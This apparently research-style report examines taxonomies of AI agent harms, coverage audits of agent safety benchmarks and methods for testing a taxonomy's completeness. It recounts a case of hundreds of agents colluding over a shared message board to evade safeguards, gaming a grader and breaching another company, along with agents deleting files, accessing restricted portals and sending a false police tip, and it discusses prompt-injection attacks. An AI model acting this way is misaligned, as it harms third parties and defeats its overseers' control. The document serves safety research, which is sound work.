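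The scheme in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the paper about 17 months before the attack.

Three failure modes were derived top-down from two questions: whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' goals are identical, partly shared or opposed.

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to align their behavior. In one experiment, two models learned the driving conventions of different countries, one yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.
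- **Conflict** occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In a benchmark on sharing resources such as fish stocks, groups of even the most advanced models avoided collapse in only 54% of cases.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. After German gas stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

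The grid does not include cooperation failures between agents with completely opposed goals, because such agents cannot cooperate when one can gain only at another's expense.

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of these failures. They draw on game theory, the study of complex systems and computer security for these factors, rather than deriving them from the grid. They stress that the list is not exhaustive and that its entries overlap.

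| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learns to manipulate a financial benchmark and misleads other traders |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the whole group | A false claim spreads as agents pass it on |
| Selection pressures | Training or market choice favors undesirable behavior | Competition rewards agents that don't cooperate |
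| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | The "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or are bound by bad ones | An automated deterrent retaliates after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | Several safe models together complete a task that each would refuse |
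| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack or be attacked | One compromised agent passes an attack on to others |

They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single agent. They illustrate the risks they include with real events or experiments where possible, although several examples involve pricing or trading programs much simpler than today's agents.

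The scheme describes the Hugging Face incident better than the five-part claim does. The cooperation was collusion, since OpenAI didn't want it. The incident also involved some miscoordination, because agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Hammond and colleagues had warned that agents might work together to overcome their individual safeguards. They identified this danger by reasoning from goals, well before anyone could have found it in an incident record.

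This case doesn't fit the grid perfectly, because the grid is meant for agents that people want either to cooperate or to compete, and OpenAI wanted its agents not to interact. Only the broader definition of collusion, as any unwanted cooperation, covers it. The scheme also classifies the relationship between agents and covers little of the damage, so a record would still need a separate label for the stolen data.

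### How other schemes admit such harm

Two entries in OWASP's agentic Top 10 concern groups of agents. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) would fit only side events, such as one agent accidentally impersonating another, because most messages on the board were what they appeared to be. Cascading failures (ASI08) fits if a shared plan to cheat counts as a spreading fault. A third entry, rogue agents (ASI10), fits each attacker individually and would fit equally well if there had been only one.

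The MIT AI Risk Repository's multi-agent risks subdomain, in domain 7, could in principle cover the whole incident. But coders who choose one domain per incident could also justify choosing "security vulnerabilities and attacks" in domain 2, or "AI pursuing its own goals" in domain 7. The AI Incident Database's published labels suggest that coders rarely choose the multi-agent subdomain. Nearly all domain 7 incidents are labeled as lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for multi-agent risks.

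*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) includes multi-agent risks among its ten main categories, defining them as hazards that emerge from interaction, some of which are absent when agents work alone. Its examples are collusion, cascading failures, leaks between contexts that should stay separate, harmful behavior that no single agent's designer intended, and poor coordination. But if a compromised agent plants instructions in another agent's messages, the paper classifies this as prompt injection. Applying this distinction requires knowing whether the first agent was compromised, which may not be clear from a log of messages.

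None of the 15 final categories in the workplace taxonomy is named for interaction between agents, even though the material used to build it covered interaction. La Malfa and colleagues took their 11 agent failures from an attack on a live multi-agent system. They also prompted the language model to consider interactions between agents, such as conflicting actions caused by missing coordination rules. A conflict between two scheduling agents would probably go under "operational failures", which describes the result but not that two agents were involved.

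MAST, the taxonomy built from traces of agent teams, classifies how teams fail at their tasks, including through poor coordination. The agents on the board coordinated well, but toward something harmful.

The Decoder reports that METR's proposal for investigating serious incidents includes the question of whether different instances of a model colluded. An incident database could add a field for this, but to make it useful, the database would also need to record the number of agents, the channel they used and the role each group played.

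### Rebuilding the first step

Wang and colleagues used ROGUE-AI to test how the cooperation began. They didn't try to reproduce the attack, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure.

The experiment used 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, running in separate containers. Half couldn't finish their task because, according to a note in their workspace, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the configuration listed a message board, and no rule forbade messaging. All 35 blocked agents read other agents' posts, and 11 posted a request for their key. The first request appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started.

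In the matched control, the same line listed a read-only copy of files instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. Only half of those agents were blocked, so the closest comparison is between 11 of 35 and none of 35.

Wang and colleagues compared all the agents in both versions with Fisher's exact test (p = 0.0003). The test treats each agent as an independent trial, but agents that can read each other's posts may influence each other, and one early request could have prompted several more. Many short runs, each counted as one result, would give a more reliable estimate.

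A rule against messaging other workers did not prevent the behavior. In runs with the rule, 39 of 50 blocked agents still posted, compared with 11 of 35 in the first run, which had no such rule. This doesn't show that the rule increased posting, because the later runs also included a sentence about scoring that the first run lacked.

The experiment did not come close to producing a joint attack. No agent shared a key, because none of the 233 agents that held one across the runs opened the board. The board was also ready-made, whereas OpenAI's agents had made theirs out of a service intended for software packages. The result supports the narrow claim that agents which can't finish a task will ask strangers for help if they know of a channel. It does little to explain why the strangers in July answered.

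### New kinds of harm or old failures at scale

A skeptic can explain much of the incident without a new category. OpenAI names a primary driver as reward hacking, in which agents earn a high score in a way nobody intended, and illustrates it with a boat-racing program from about a decade ago. Using somebody else's credentials is also a familiar offense. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because collaboration between agents is an industry trend. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and believes the unauthorized messaging grew out of this training.

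The high rate of joining is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model. Copies of one model in similar situations will often make the same choice without influencing each other. Hammond and colleagues classify such correlated failures as network effects, but a skeptic could call them one failure repeated many times.

The agents combined their discoveries, which repetition alone doesn't explain. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and any given agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about one in 830,000. If they share what they find, each discovery can come from a different agent. The chance that at least one agent makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, so the chance that the group makes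 all three is about 34%.

The numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the effect of sharing in this case, because the agent that posted the credentials also made the first breach the next morning. But Wijk and colleagues found other work that depended on the group. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information about the grader. The others could receive this information only after the collecting agent's run had ended, so an isolated agent would gain nothing by collecting it. The investigators conclude that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results alone.

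The direct test would be to run the same agents with the same tasks and budgets but no way to communicate, and compare the harm. The existing transcripts can't replace this test because OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the board. They don't show how often similar agents without the board tried to break into other companies.

On the present evidence, the skeptic is mostly right that existing categories can describe the consequences and each agent's individual mistakes. But how the agents influenced and equipped one another is a separate part of the mechanism, and leaving it out would lead developers to the wrong fix. Training one model not to attack might reduce the number of attackers, but closing the shared channel would have prevented them from pooling their work.

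Incident records contain too few such cases to show how common they are. In ROGUE-AI's set, only 8 of the 199 eligible incidents (4%) have a multi-agent setting. These incidents were unusually reproducible, with 7 of 9 replications supported, compared with 32 of 108 overall. The true share of incidents involving several agents may be higher, because ROGUE-AI assigns each incident only one setting and treats vendors' evaluations, where the Hugging Face incident took place, as a separate setting.

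Victims may also be unable to tell how many agents were involved. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent" (Fortune, 2026). The number 700 comes from transcripts and messages that only OpenAI held.

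## Checking what agent safety benchmarks cover

Incident records contain few cases of agents working together, so developers who want to prevent that kind of harm have to rely on tests. A coverage audit checks whether a benchmark, or a group of benchmarks, includes tests for the harms on a given list. The auditor chooses a reference list, assigns each test case to a category on it, and looks for categories without any cases. The result is usually a single figure:

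coverage = categories with at least one test case / all categories on the list

A benchmark's measured coverage depends largely on which list of harms it is checked against. A harm that isn't on the list can't show up as a gap, and a short list of broad categories is easier to cover than a long list of narrow ones. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security flaws in software, includes all ten categories of OWASP's Top 10 for web applications. It contains 114 of the 248 specific weaknesses that OWASP assigns to those categories (46%), and 183 of the 694 weaknesses on a fuller list (26%).

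To find harms they have overlooked, auditors have to start from an outside list and look for each of its entries among their own categories. If they start from their own categories instead, an overlooked harm never comes up. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) starts from 12 risk areas from NIST and reports seven direct matches, four partial matches and one gap, intellectual property.

### InjecAgent and the Agent Incident Registry

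Kumar and colleagues used their registry to audit InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Each of its 1,054 cases gives an agent an ordinary request and hides an attacker's instruction in the data that one of the agent's tools returns. The registry lists 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of product or component involved in an incident. InjecAgent's cases cover three of them: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). The other nine, including MCP servers, memory stores and multi-agent systems, have no cases.

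The figure of three depends on how Kumar and colleagues mapped InjecAgent's cases to surfaces. All the cases run in the same generic test program, so a literal mapping would put them on a single surface, "agent framework". Kumar and colleagues instead classified each user tool by the kind of product that would normally use it. The benchmark combines each of 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases, so 434 cases correspond to 7 tools and 186 to 3. The distribution therefore depends on 17 decisions about tools, and the large number of cases doesn't make it more reliable.

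The result for triggers is more robust. An attacker triggers every InjecAgent case through indirect injection, one of the registry's eight trigger families. No case resembles the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, such as destructive shell commands or posts that nobody had ordered. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for those failures by varying the agent's workload, stored data, permissions and chances of recovery without planting hostile content. Some of ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents already do this.

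InjecAgent was designed to test injection, so the gap is not a flaw in the benchmark. It becomes a problem when a company presents a good InjecAgent score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues also warn against using the number of records to set priorities for testing.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) also audited InjecAgent, but used a different list. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, they sorted 507 types of attack on language models into a grid of four targets and six techniques. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, another injection benchmark, cover the same two of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful output, covers four more, so the three benchmarks together cover 25% of the grid.

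But the cells differ greatly in size. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so coverage would be 81% if each type counted equally. That figure would be far too high, because 364 of the 409 are in HarmBench's four cells and HarmBench uses only 18 attack methods. The sorting also seems inconsistent, since one of InjecAgent's two cells (stealing information through indirect injection) contains none of the 507 types. Every entry on this list is an attack, so a failure without an attacker could never appear as an empty cell.

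### One taxonomy with three scores

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes guard models that Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, released in July. The models use a taxonomy of 185 risk variants, which the company's researchers compared with three OWASP lists.

| OWASP list | Items covered | Share | Items not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | 8 of 10 | 80% | Supply chain; misinformation |
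| Agentic threats (T1–T17) | 8 of 17 | 47% | Cascading hallucinations; misaligned and deceptive behavior; untraceable actions; overwhelming people with approval requests; all four multi-agent threats; supply chain compromise |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% | Supply chain; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures; rogue agents |

The taxonomy is the same in each row. The guard models examine one user message or one agent reply at a time, so the researchers left out every risk that can't be detected in a single piece of text. This excludes most harms that develop between agents. The restriction lowers coverage of the threat list, which has four entries for such harms, by 24 percentage points. It doesn't lower coverage of the LLM list, which has none. A company could truthfully advertise the 80% and omit the 47%, but Ant Group's researchers published all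 three figures.

The comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers built the taxonomy from a survey of the same three OWASP documents. We should expect matches, so the gaps are more informative. They include misaligned behavior and untraceable actions, the two OWASP threats that need no attacker.

Some of the matches are also generous. Goal hijacking counts as covered, but the researchers acknowledge that their models can't detect gradual hijacking over several turns. Tool misuse also counts as covered, although the taxonomy defines it mainly as requests that induce an agent to do something destructive. Lemkin never asked Replit's agent to delete anything, so the guard could have caught that deletion only if it checked the agent's reply and the reply contained the dangerous command.

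The researchers also tested the guard on cases from five outside benchmarks, keeping only those that fit their own categories and that a single message could reveal. This left 562 cases, including 90 from InjecAgent. The largest model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed risks and false alarms, was 91%. This fairly tests how well the guard recognizes risks within its scope, but it can't show which risks the taxonomy lacks.

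### Forty benchmarks and ten risks

Li, Fung and colleagues audited 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They classed a benchmark's coverage of a risk as primary if the benchmark explicitly aims to test that risk, and as secondary if some of its cases touch on the risk without that aim. A benchmark can have primary coverage of several risks.

| Risk | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
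|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 |
| Memory and state | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy and data | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse and unsafe actions | 5 |
| Harmful tasks at a user's request | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Environment and ecosystem | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Coverage is 90% by the usual formula. The only category without primary coverage is robustness, which includes errors that build up over a long plan and agents that behave safely under one wording of a request but not another. Seven benchmarks have secondary coverage of robustness.

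Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the number of benchmarks overstates how thoroughly they test for harm. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools, and none tests how failures cascade between agents or how coordination develops over a long period. The Hugging Face incident took place over a long period and involved a channel that nobody had planned. Six of the nine measure safety but not whether the agents do useful work, so a group of agents that refused every task could get a perfect score. The three environment benchmarks all concern physical hazards in households, although the category also includes supply chain attacks and financial liability.

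Memory has the second-highest count, but all the benchmarks devoted to it involve planted or poisoned content. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its conversation history and condenses it, which can silently remove an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues cite a user who gave the agent OpenClaw that instruction in early 2026 and then watched it delete an inbox. Every agent with a limited context must eventually condense or drop something, so this gap affects ordinary use.

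The audited benchmarks also cover outside attackers more than dangers from the agent itself. In 13 of the 40 benchmarks, the danger comes from malicious content in the agent's surroundings, and in four it comes from a user who asks for something harmful. Another nine study interaction between agents, and several include a hostile agent. Only six test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown.

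Fourteen of the 40 benchmarks need no outside adversary, so not all of them share InjecAgent's gap. These are the six on agents' own tendencies and the remaining eight, in which the pressure comes from the task, for example a performance target that the agent can reach only by breaking a rule. In OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark with real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the vulnerable tasks even when the request was harmless.

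The counts depend largely on the judgment of the first author, who assigned the categories. Three language models then looked for mistakes and suggested no change in 99.1% of the matrix's cells. But the models could see the existing labels, and the researchers warn that this figure probably overstates reliability.

#### Two tests of the same category

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Two of the benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, primarily cover indirect injection. Ten models resisted all 50 sampled attacks on InjecAgent, but attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against those same models between 50% and 100% of the time.

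Three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0% on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. That doesn't explain why the same agents ignored every instruction planted by InjecAgent, so the AgentDojo scores deserve some caution. Still, a company that needed one test for the injection category could have picked either benchmark, and its choice would have determined whether its agent looked safe.

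Even within one benchmark, how the tests present a threat can affect the results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) varied the presentation but kept the threat the same. Over 28,904 runs, this shifted attack success rates substantially on two benchmarks and much less on AgentDojo. Removing wording that hinted at a threat made attacks succeed more often.

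### SafeAudit's search inside covered categories

A category can have many tests and still omit most of the situations in which the harm might occur. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for such situations without a reference list of harms. Their system, SafeAudit, starts from the tools in one test environment, such as an email account, and works as follows:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly trigger, and the point at which each could go wrong.
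2. The model turns each sequence into concrete requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent.
3. For every case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". The researchers keep a small set that is enough to prevent the benchmark's failures, between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
4. The agent attempts the generated cases while the researchers add these rules to its instructions one after another. They remove a case as soon as the agent handles it safely.

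In one example, a user asks the agent to forward a confidential financial report to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the report to the contractor. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the mechanism is the same as in ROGUE-AI's "wrong target" incidents. Other generated cases involve deception, such as a message that imitates a trusted supplier.

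The measure is the share of cases that the benchmark's rules can't fix:

uncovered rate = generated cases that remain unsafe after all the rules / all generated cases

GPT-4o-mini, for example, still acted unsafely in 282 of 500 cases (56.4%) in the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench. The next table shows averages across the four environments that Chen and colleagues chose from each benchmark.

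| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns. The average share missed over all 36 combinations of environment and model is 31%, but every result for AgentHarm is below 20%.

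The uncovered rate also depends on the agent. On Agent-SafetyBench, it ranged from 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. A capable model can apply a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention. A weak model may fail before it can do any damage, which could explain Llama's low rate. Without the rules, Llama completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks when the agent is the same, but it doesn't measure the share of dangers that a benchmark lacks.

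The generator's instructions raise the rate because they tell the model to maximize resistance to rules and to discard failures that a simple rule would block. This is a sensible way to find exceptions, but the resulting cases are not a sample of what users ask for. The simplest comparison method just asks a model to list failures, without any such instruction, so SafeAudit's higher rates partly reflect a difference in the task.

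The procedure for removing cases lowers the rate. Every new rule gives the agent another attempt, and one safe verdict removes a case, even if the agent was safe only by chance. A language model that is 91.5% accurate judges the attempts. When Chen and colleagues used a different judge, the rate for email fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

They also report that the uncovered rate rose and then leveled off as they increased the number of cases from 10 to 100, which they interpret as progress toward fuller coverage. But the plateau doesn't show that the generator was running out of unsafe patterns, because any proportion stabilizes as a sample grows.

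Even with these reservations, SafeAudit can find gaps inside categories that a coverage map marks as covered. An auditor would mark "email" as covered in Agent-SafetyBench, yet hundreds of generated email cases got past the rules drawn from the benchmark's own cases. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases also differed from every benchmark case in how the error arose, at which step, or what distinguished the right choice from the wrong one. But SafeAudit can find only what its generator proposes for the tools it receives, so it would not discover that a benchmark lacks multi-agent tests.

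### Touched and tested categories

A benchmark touches a category if at least one of its cases involves that kind of harm. It tests the category if it scores the harm separately, in situations varied enough for a good score to be evidence that an agent avoids it. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) applies a similar distinction to 15 agent benchmarks, giving 0 points if an aspect of behavior is absent, 1 if the tasks exercise it implicitly, and 2 if the benchmark scores it directly. WebArena, for example, gets 1 point for decisions about whether to act, ask or stop, because agents constantly have to make them during its website tasks, but the benchmark mainly reports whether they finished the task.

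Many safety benchmarks can test only superficially for the harms that agents cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of 210 AI safety benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. Such a benchmark can include a question about whether a model would delete a database, but it doesn't test whether the model deletes one when it has access and a reason to do so.

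Benchmarks can also have many cases overall but very few in one category. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped benchmark questions to four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, mostly because they are about hallucination and bias, and only 0.4% relate to loss of control. An audit that only checked whether each risk had any questions would still report 100% coverage.

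An audit would be harder to misread if it reported the following:

- the name and version of the reference list, and whether the benchmark's makers used that list to build it
- the matching rule, and how often a second person who hadn't seen the labels chose the same category
- separate totals for absent, touched and tested categories
- the number of cases in each category, and how many distinct tools, tasks and attacks they combine
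- who or what triggers the harm, including cases without an attacker
- the realism of the environment, and whether the agent still completed useful work
- the variation in results across repeated runs and different wordings
- the cases that fit no category on the list

Keeping the totals separate prevents partial matches from inflating the headline figure. In its abstract, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* inflates its figure by counting the three partly represented OWASP categories as covered. Cases that fit no category matter because they reveal gaps in the list. In CWE-bench, 71 of the 185 weaknesses, including most memory-handling errors, belong to none of OWASP's ten categories.

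With this information, the memory entry in the 40-benchmark audit would be more useful than a count of seven. It would show that seven benchmarks test attacks on an agent's memory, but none tests whether the agent keeps its safety instructions when it condenses its own history.

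## Testing whether a taxonomy is complete

A coverage audit can't reveal harms missing from its reference list, and nobody has a complete list of agent harms. Researchers can still look for gaps in a taxonomy by applying it to new incidents, by estimating how many classes remain unseen, or by having someone describe cases without using it.

### Three claims of completeness

People who call a taxonomy complete may be making any of three claims:

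- Coders can assign every case to some category.
- Every assignment is informative, so knowing the category helps somebody understand or prevent the harm.
- No kind of harm is missing.

An "other" category makes every case assignable. In the Agent Incident Registry, for example, 113 of the 487 records have "other" as their trigger. A tester who wants to recreate these events learns only that none of the seven named triggers fits. The records could share a trigger that nobody has named, or they could have little in common. Kumar and colleagues kept the more detailed wording from which they derived each label, so somebody could look for groups in it. Twenty records with similar wording would be a good reason to add a category.

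A named category can also be uninformative if it is too broad. The MIT domain for system failures, for example, received about half of the workers' classifications. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether incident categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be specific enough to be useful. One rough check is to draw pairs of cases from the same category and ask whether the same fix would have prevented both.

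A taxonomy is incomplete if even one kind of harm fits none of its categories, so successfully assigning any number of cases cannot prove that it is complete. Missing categories are also easy to overlook, because coders who have to choose a category will put a new kind of harm in the nearest one, where it looks like any other case.

### Testing a frozen codebook on later incidents

A fairer test lets coders refuse to choose:

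1. Freeze the categories, definitions and decision rules on a stated date.
2. Collect incidents that became public after that date, using search rules written beforehand.
3. Have two people code each incident independently. Besides the named categories, offer them "no fit", "too little information" and "not an agent incident". Count "other" as no fit.
4. Calculate the no-fit rate, and read the no-fit cases together to see whether several describe the same thing.

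no-fit rate = incidents that fit no named category / all agent incidents with enough information

The extra options keep bad cases out of the calculation. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* would fit any category for deleted data, but the broadcaster blamed human error. Without a way to reject the story, coders would count it as a case the taxonomy covers.

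Showing that the misfit rate is low also requires a reasonably large sample. If coders find no misfits among n randomly chosen incidents, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is still about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 incidents.

#### Three incidents from autumn 2026

The registry suits this test because Kumar and colleagues froze the records for their analysis on September 5, 2026, and keep later additions in separate versions. At least three agent incidents have become public since then.

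Sandle (2026) reports in *Australia's Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* that in September an OpenAI agent accessed a non-public portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent it on July 18, during a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits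 Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

On November 4, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a task that involved renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

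The labels in the next table come from applying the published definitions to these news accounts.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip | Law notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry trigger | Agent's own action, no adversary | Agent's own action, no adversary | Agent's own action, no adversary |
| OWASP code under the registry's rules | ASI03, possibly ASI10 | ASI02, possibly ASI10 | ASI02 |
| ROGUE-AI root cause | Goal overreach or unchecked authority | Unchecked authority | Wrong target or unchecked authority |
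| AgentDoG real-world harm | Security and system integrity | Public services and resources | No category names destroyed data |

All three cases fit the registry's triggers, so the no-fit rate is zero. This is weak evidence that the triggers are complete, because with only three cases the true rate could be as high as 63%. The three cases are an intrusion, an invented testimony and a deletion, but they all get the same label, so somebody who knew only the trigger could not tell which safeguard was missing.

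The police tip is harder to classify under ROGUE-AI's root causes. "Fabrication" requires that somebody relied on the false statement, and the police did not. "Goal overreach" requires the agent to leave its assigned scope, but its task was to act on whatever page it reached. That leaves "unchecked authority", which applies only when no other cause does. A coder could reasonably choose "no fit" instead.

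The deletion of the law notes has a mechanism that fits a named root cause, but its consequence has no clear place in AgentDoG's list. The police tip has the opposite problem, so a test would need to check both mechanisms and consequences to flag both incidents.

The law notes are the only independent test of ROGUE-AI's causes, because ROGUE-AI's collection already includes the Medicare case and its search continued into October.

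#### Repeated kinds of incident

The most common kinds of incident have the most effect on the no-fit rate. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite an instruction to change only a test copy, according to Cross. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so the incident fits easily under "wrong target". Each further deletion of this kind lowers the no-fit rate without testing the taxonomy in a new way.

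Testers also need a rule for counting related events. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes an event similar to the Medicare incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and the answer can change the no-fit rate. One solution is to report the rate twice, once for all incidents and once with similar incidents merged.

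### Estimating how many classes remain unseen

Researchers use saturation to decide when to stop coding, and two statistical formulas estimate what they may have missed. Wang and colleagues did not use either formula, but the counts they published for ROGUE-AI are enough to apply both. Of the 38 classes of setting and root cause among the 199 incidents, 14 contain one incident and six contain two.

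The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next incident will belong to a new class:

chance of a new class = classes seen once / all incidents = 14 / 199 ≈ 7%

An incident taken out of the collection and added back last would open a new class only if no other incident shared its class. This is true of 14 of the 199 incidents.

Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area, gives the total number of classes:

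estimated classes = classes seen + (classes seen once)² / (2 × classes seen twice) = 38 + 14² / (2 × 6) ≈ 54

If many classes have turned up once and few have turned up twice, there are probably others that have not turned up yet. Here the Chao1 estimate is about 16 unseen classes. Together they would account for roughly 7% of incidents, so an average unseen class would appear about once in 230 incidents. Statisticians usually treat Chao1 as a lower bound because it can't detect large numbers of extremely rare classes.

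#### New classes and new causes

A new class in this calculation is usually a known root cause in a new setting, not a new kind of harm. Of the 14 classes with one incident, 13 have a root cause that also occurs in another setting. For example, only one incident involves a personal assistant acting on the wrong target, but 21 involve coding agents doing so. The exception is "manipulation", which has only one incident in the collection.

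The Good-Turing estimate for root causes alone is 1/199, or 0.5%, so the 7% is mostly the chance of seeing a familiar cause in a new setting. That chance matters to someone who builds tests for each setting, but it is little help in judging whether the nine causes are adequate.

The 0.5% can't show that the categories are adequate either. The labeling models had to choose from a fixed list of nine causes, so an incident with any other cause would have received the closest label or "unchecked authority". Both formulas can estimate only how many of the 52 empty combinations of setting and cause will turn up in later incidents, so they can't count harms outside that grid.

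#### Unequal chances of inclusion

Both formulas also assume that incidents are drawn independently from a mix that stays the same. ROGUE-AI did not collect incidents at random. In the first round, eight search agents each searched a different area of agent use, which may have turned up more incidents from rare settings than a random sample would. The mix also changed quickly, as incidents without an attacker became much more common in 2026. Kinds of harm that nobody reports could not be included.

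Small changes in the counts can also shift the estimate. Six classes have exactly two incidents. If two of them each gained a third, Chao1 would rise from 54 to about 63, although nobody had found a new class. Mislabeling a single incident can also shift the estimate, because it can create or remove a class.

Wang and colleagues have published the full list of incidents, so a more direct check would be to calculate a Good-Turing prediction from the 63 incidents of 2025 and compare it with the share of early 2026 incidents that fell into new classes. If the prediction were far too low, the 7% figure would deserve little trust.

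### Free labels from annual reports

Another way to look for gaps is to label cases without using the taxonomy and then check whether every label fits into it. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried this with a taxonomy of the AI risks that companies describe in their annual reports. The taxonomy has ten categories, such as cybersecurity and workforce impacts, and a language model applied them to 9,821 reports from UK-listed companies.

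To check whether the taxonomy was complete, Jaworski and Sutton asked a model to write its own labels for 100 passages about AI risk. The model returned usable output for 96 passages, with 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as one for exposure to AI fraud and another for the risk of fraud with generative AI. The researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six matched a category directly, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing categories, so no theme suggested that a category was missing.

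A sample of 96 passages can easily miss a rare risk. If a risk occurred in 1% of all passages, a random sample of that size would contain no example about 38% of the time. These passages came from only 30 reports by 15 companies, so they were probably less varied than a random sample. The people who merged the labels had also written the ten categories, which may have made them less likely than an outsider to notice a missing category.

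The check also missed common categories. Four of the ten never appeared as themes, including operational and technical risk. Using the fixed categories, the model had found that risk in 24.2% of all reports from 2025, when only 41.2% of reports mentioned any AI risk. If free labeling can miss a category found in more than half of the reports that mention AI risk, it could also miss one that the taxonomy lacks.

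The fixed categories may partly explain this. The model had instructions to prefer a weak match to no match, so it may have found operational risk in passages that barely mention it. Its risk labels also agreed poorly with human labels (the average Jaccard index was 0.33).

The taxonomy covers what companies say they worry about, and only seven of the 9,821 reports describe an actual harm from AI. For agents, researchers could apply the same method to incident reports and have someone who has never seen the taxonomy merge the labels.

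### Gaps that researchers found

#### Lawsuits, fines and denials

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found a large gap in an MIT taxonomy by comparing it with real events. The taxonomy classifies ways to reduce AI risk, but the same method would work for a taxonomy of harms. It sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories.

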